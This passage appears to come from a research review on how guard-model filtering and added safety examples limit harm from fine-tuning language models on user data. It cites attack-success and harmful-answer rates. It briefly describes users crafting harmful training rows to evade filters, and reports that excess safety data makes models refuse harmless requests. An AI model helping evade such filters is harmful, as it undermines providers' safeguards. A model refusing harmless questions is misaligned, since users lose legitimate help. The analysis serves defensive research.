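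The loss also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the same sample of Alpaca weakened safety severely in Qwen2.5 but much less in Llama-3. If the benign rows have already weakened a model, even a few missed harmful rows may push it past the provider's limit on harmful answers. A limit of 1% allows fewer misses than a limit of 10%.

A guard model tends to miss answers that are vague or only mildly harmful, and these may do less to teach the fine-tuned model to comply with harmful requests. If so, ten missed examples would do less damage than ten harmful examples chosen at random. But a user who writes harmful examples to evade the filter could make the most damaging ones the hardest to find.

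One way to measure the effect of missed examples is to simulate filters with different error rates. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this for a different problem, removing a capability from a model trained from scratch. Its data are simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish representing the unwanted knowledge. The researchers choose a recall and a false-positive rate, build the training set that such a filter would leave, and train a model on it. This separates the effect of the number of missed examples from the quirks of any particular filter.

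The same design would work for safety fine-tuning. A researcher could leave 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 confirmed harmful examples in otherwise identical files and fine-tune several safety-trained models on each. The sweeps by Hu et al. and Choi et al. are similar, but they start at 100 and 300 harmful examples respectively, which is more than a good filter should leave in files of that size.

### Filtering combined with another safeguard

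A provider can reduce the damage from missed examples by training on safety examples at the same time. When Ham and colleagues combined safety examples with their teacher model and its filter, at most 1.0% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful, even when 500 of the user's 1,000 examples were harmful.

That result is less informative about misses than it looks, because the filter caught almost every harmful row. The test that used the safety examples without a filter is a more useful comparison, because every harmful row stayed in the data.

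| Harmful examples in 1,000 | λ | 1,000 safety examples before the user's data | 1,000 safety examples mixed with the user's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 48.1% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 30% | 78.2% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 50% | 79.8% | 15.7% |

With 100 harmful examples left in the file, mixing in the safety examples kept harmful answers to 2.0%. The rate would presumably be no higher if a filter missed only 10 or 20 of them. The mixed training also gave higher accuracy on the user's task, school maths, at 47.9% compared with 43.4%.

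Filtering still helps because harmful examples and refusals pull the model in opposite directions. Ham and colleagues compared the gradients of the user's data with those of the safety examples during mixed training. About 35% of the gradients conflicted when the user's data was clean, and 46% when half of it was harmful. Removing harmful examples reduces this conflict, so the safety examples have less to counteract.

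These results probably overstate how well safety examples protect against unfamiliar kinds of harm, because the refusals covered requests from the same source as the harmful rows. Safety examples also outnumbered harmful ones ten to one at λ = 10%. When Hu and colleagues added only 100 safety examples to a file with 100 explicit harmful ones, the ASR was still 93%.

Too many safety examples can make a model refuse reasonable requests. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Adding about 3%, or a few hundred examples, made the models substantially safer without a significant loss of ability on standard tests. With larger amounts, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resembled dangerous ones. The training data contained no deliberately added harmful examples,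 so 3% may not be enough to offset the harmful examples a filter misses.

Developers could also combine filters with methods that harden a model before fine-tuning. In tests by Ham and colleagues, a model hardened with Booster gave harmful answers to 5.9% of prompts after training on 100 harmful examples, but to 65.1% after training on 300. A filter that caught only two-thirds of the 300 would leave 100, which Booster could handle well if the missed examples are no more damaging than average. The comparison doesn't include Booster with a filter.
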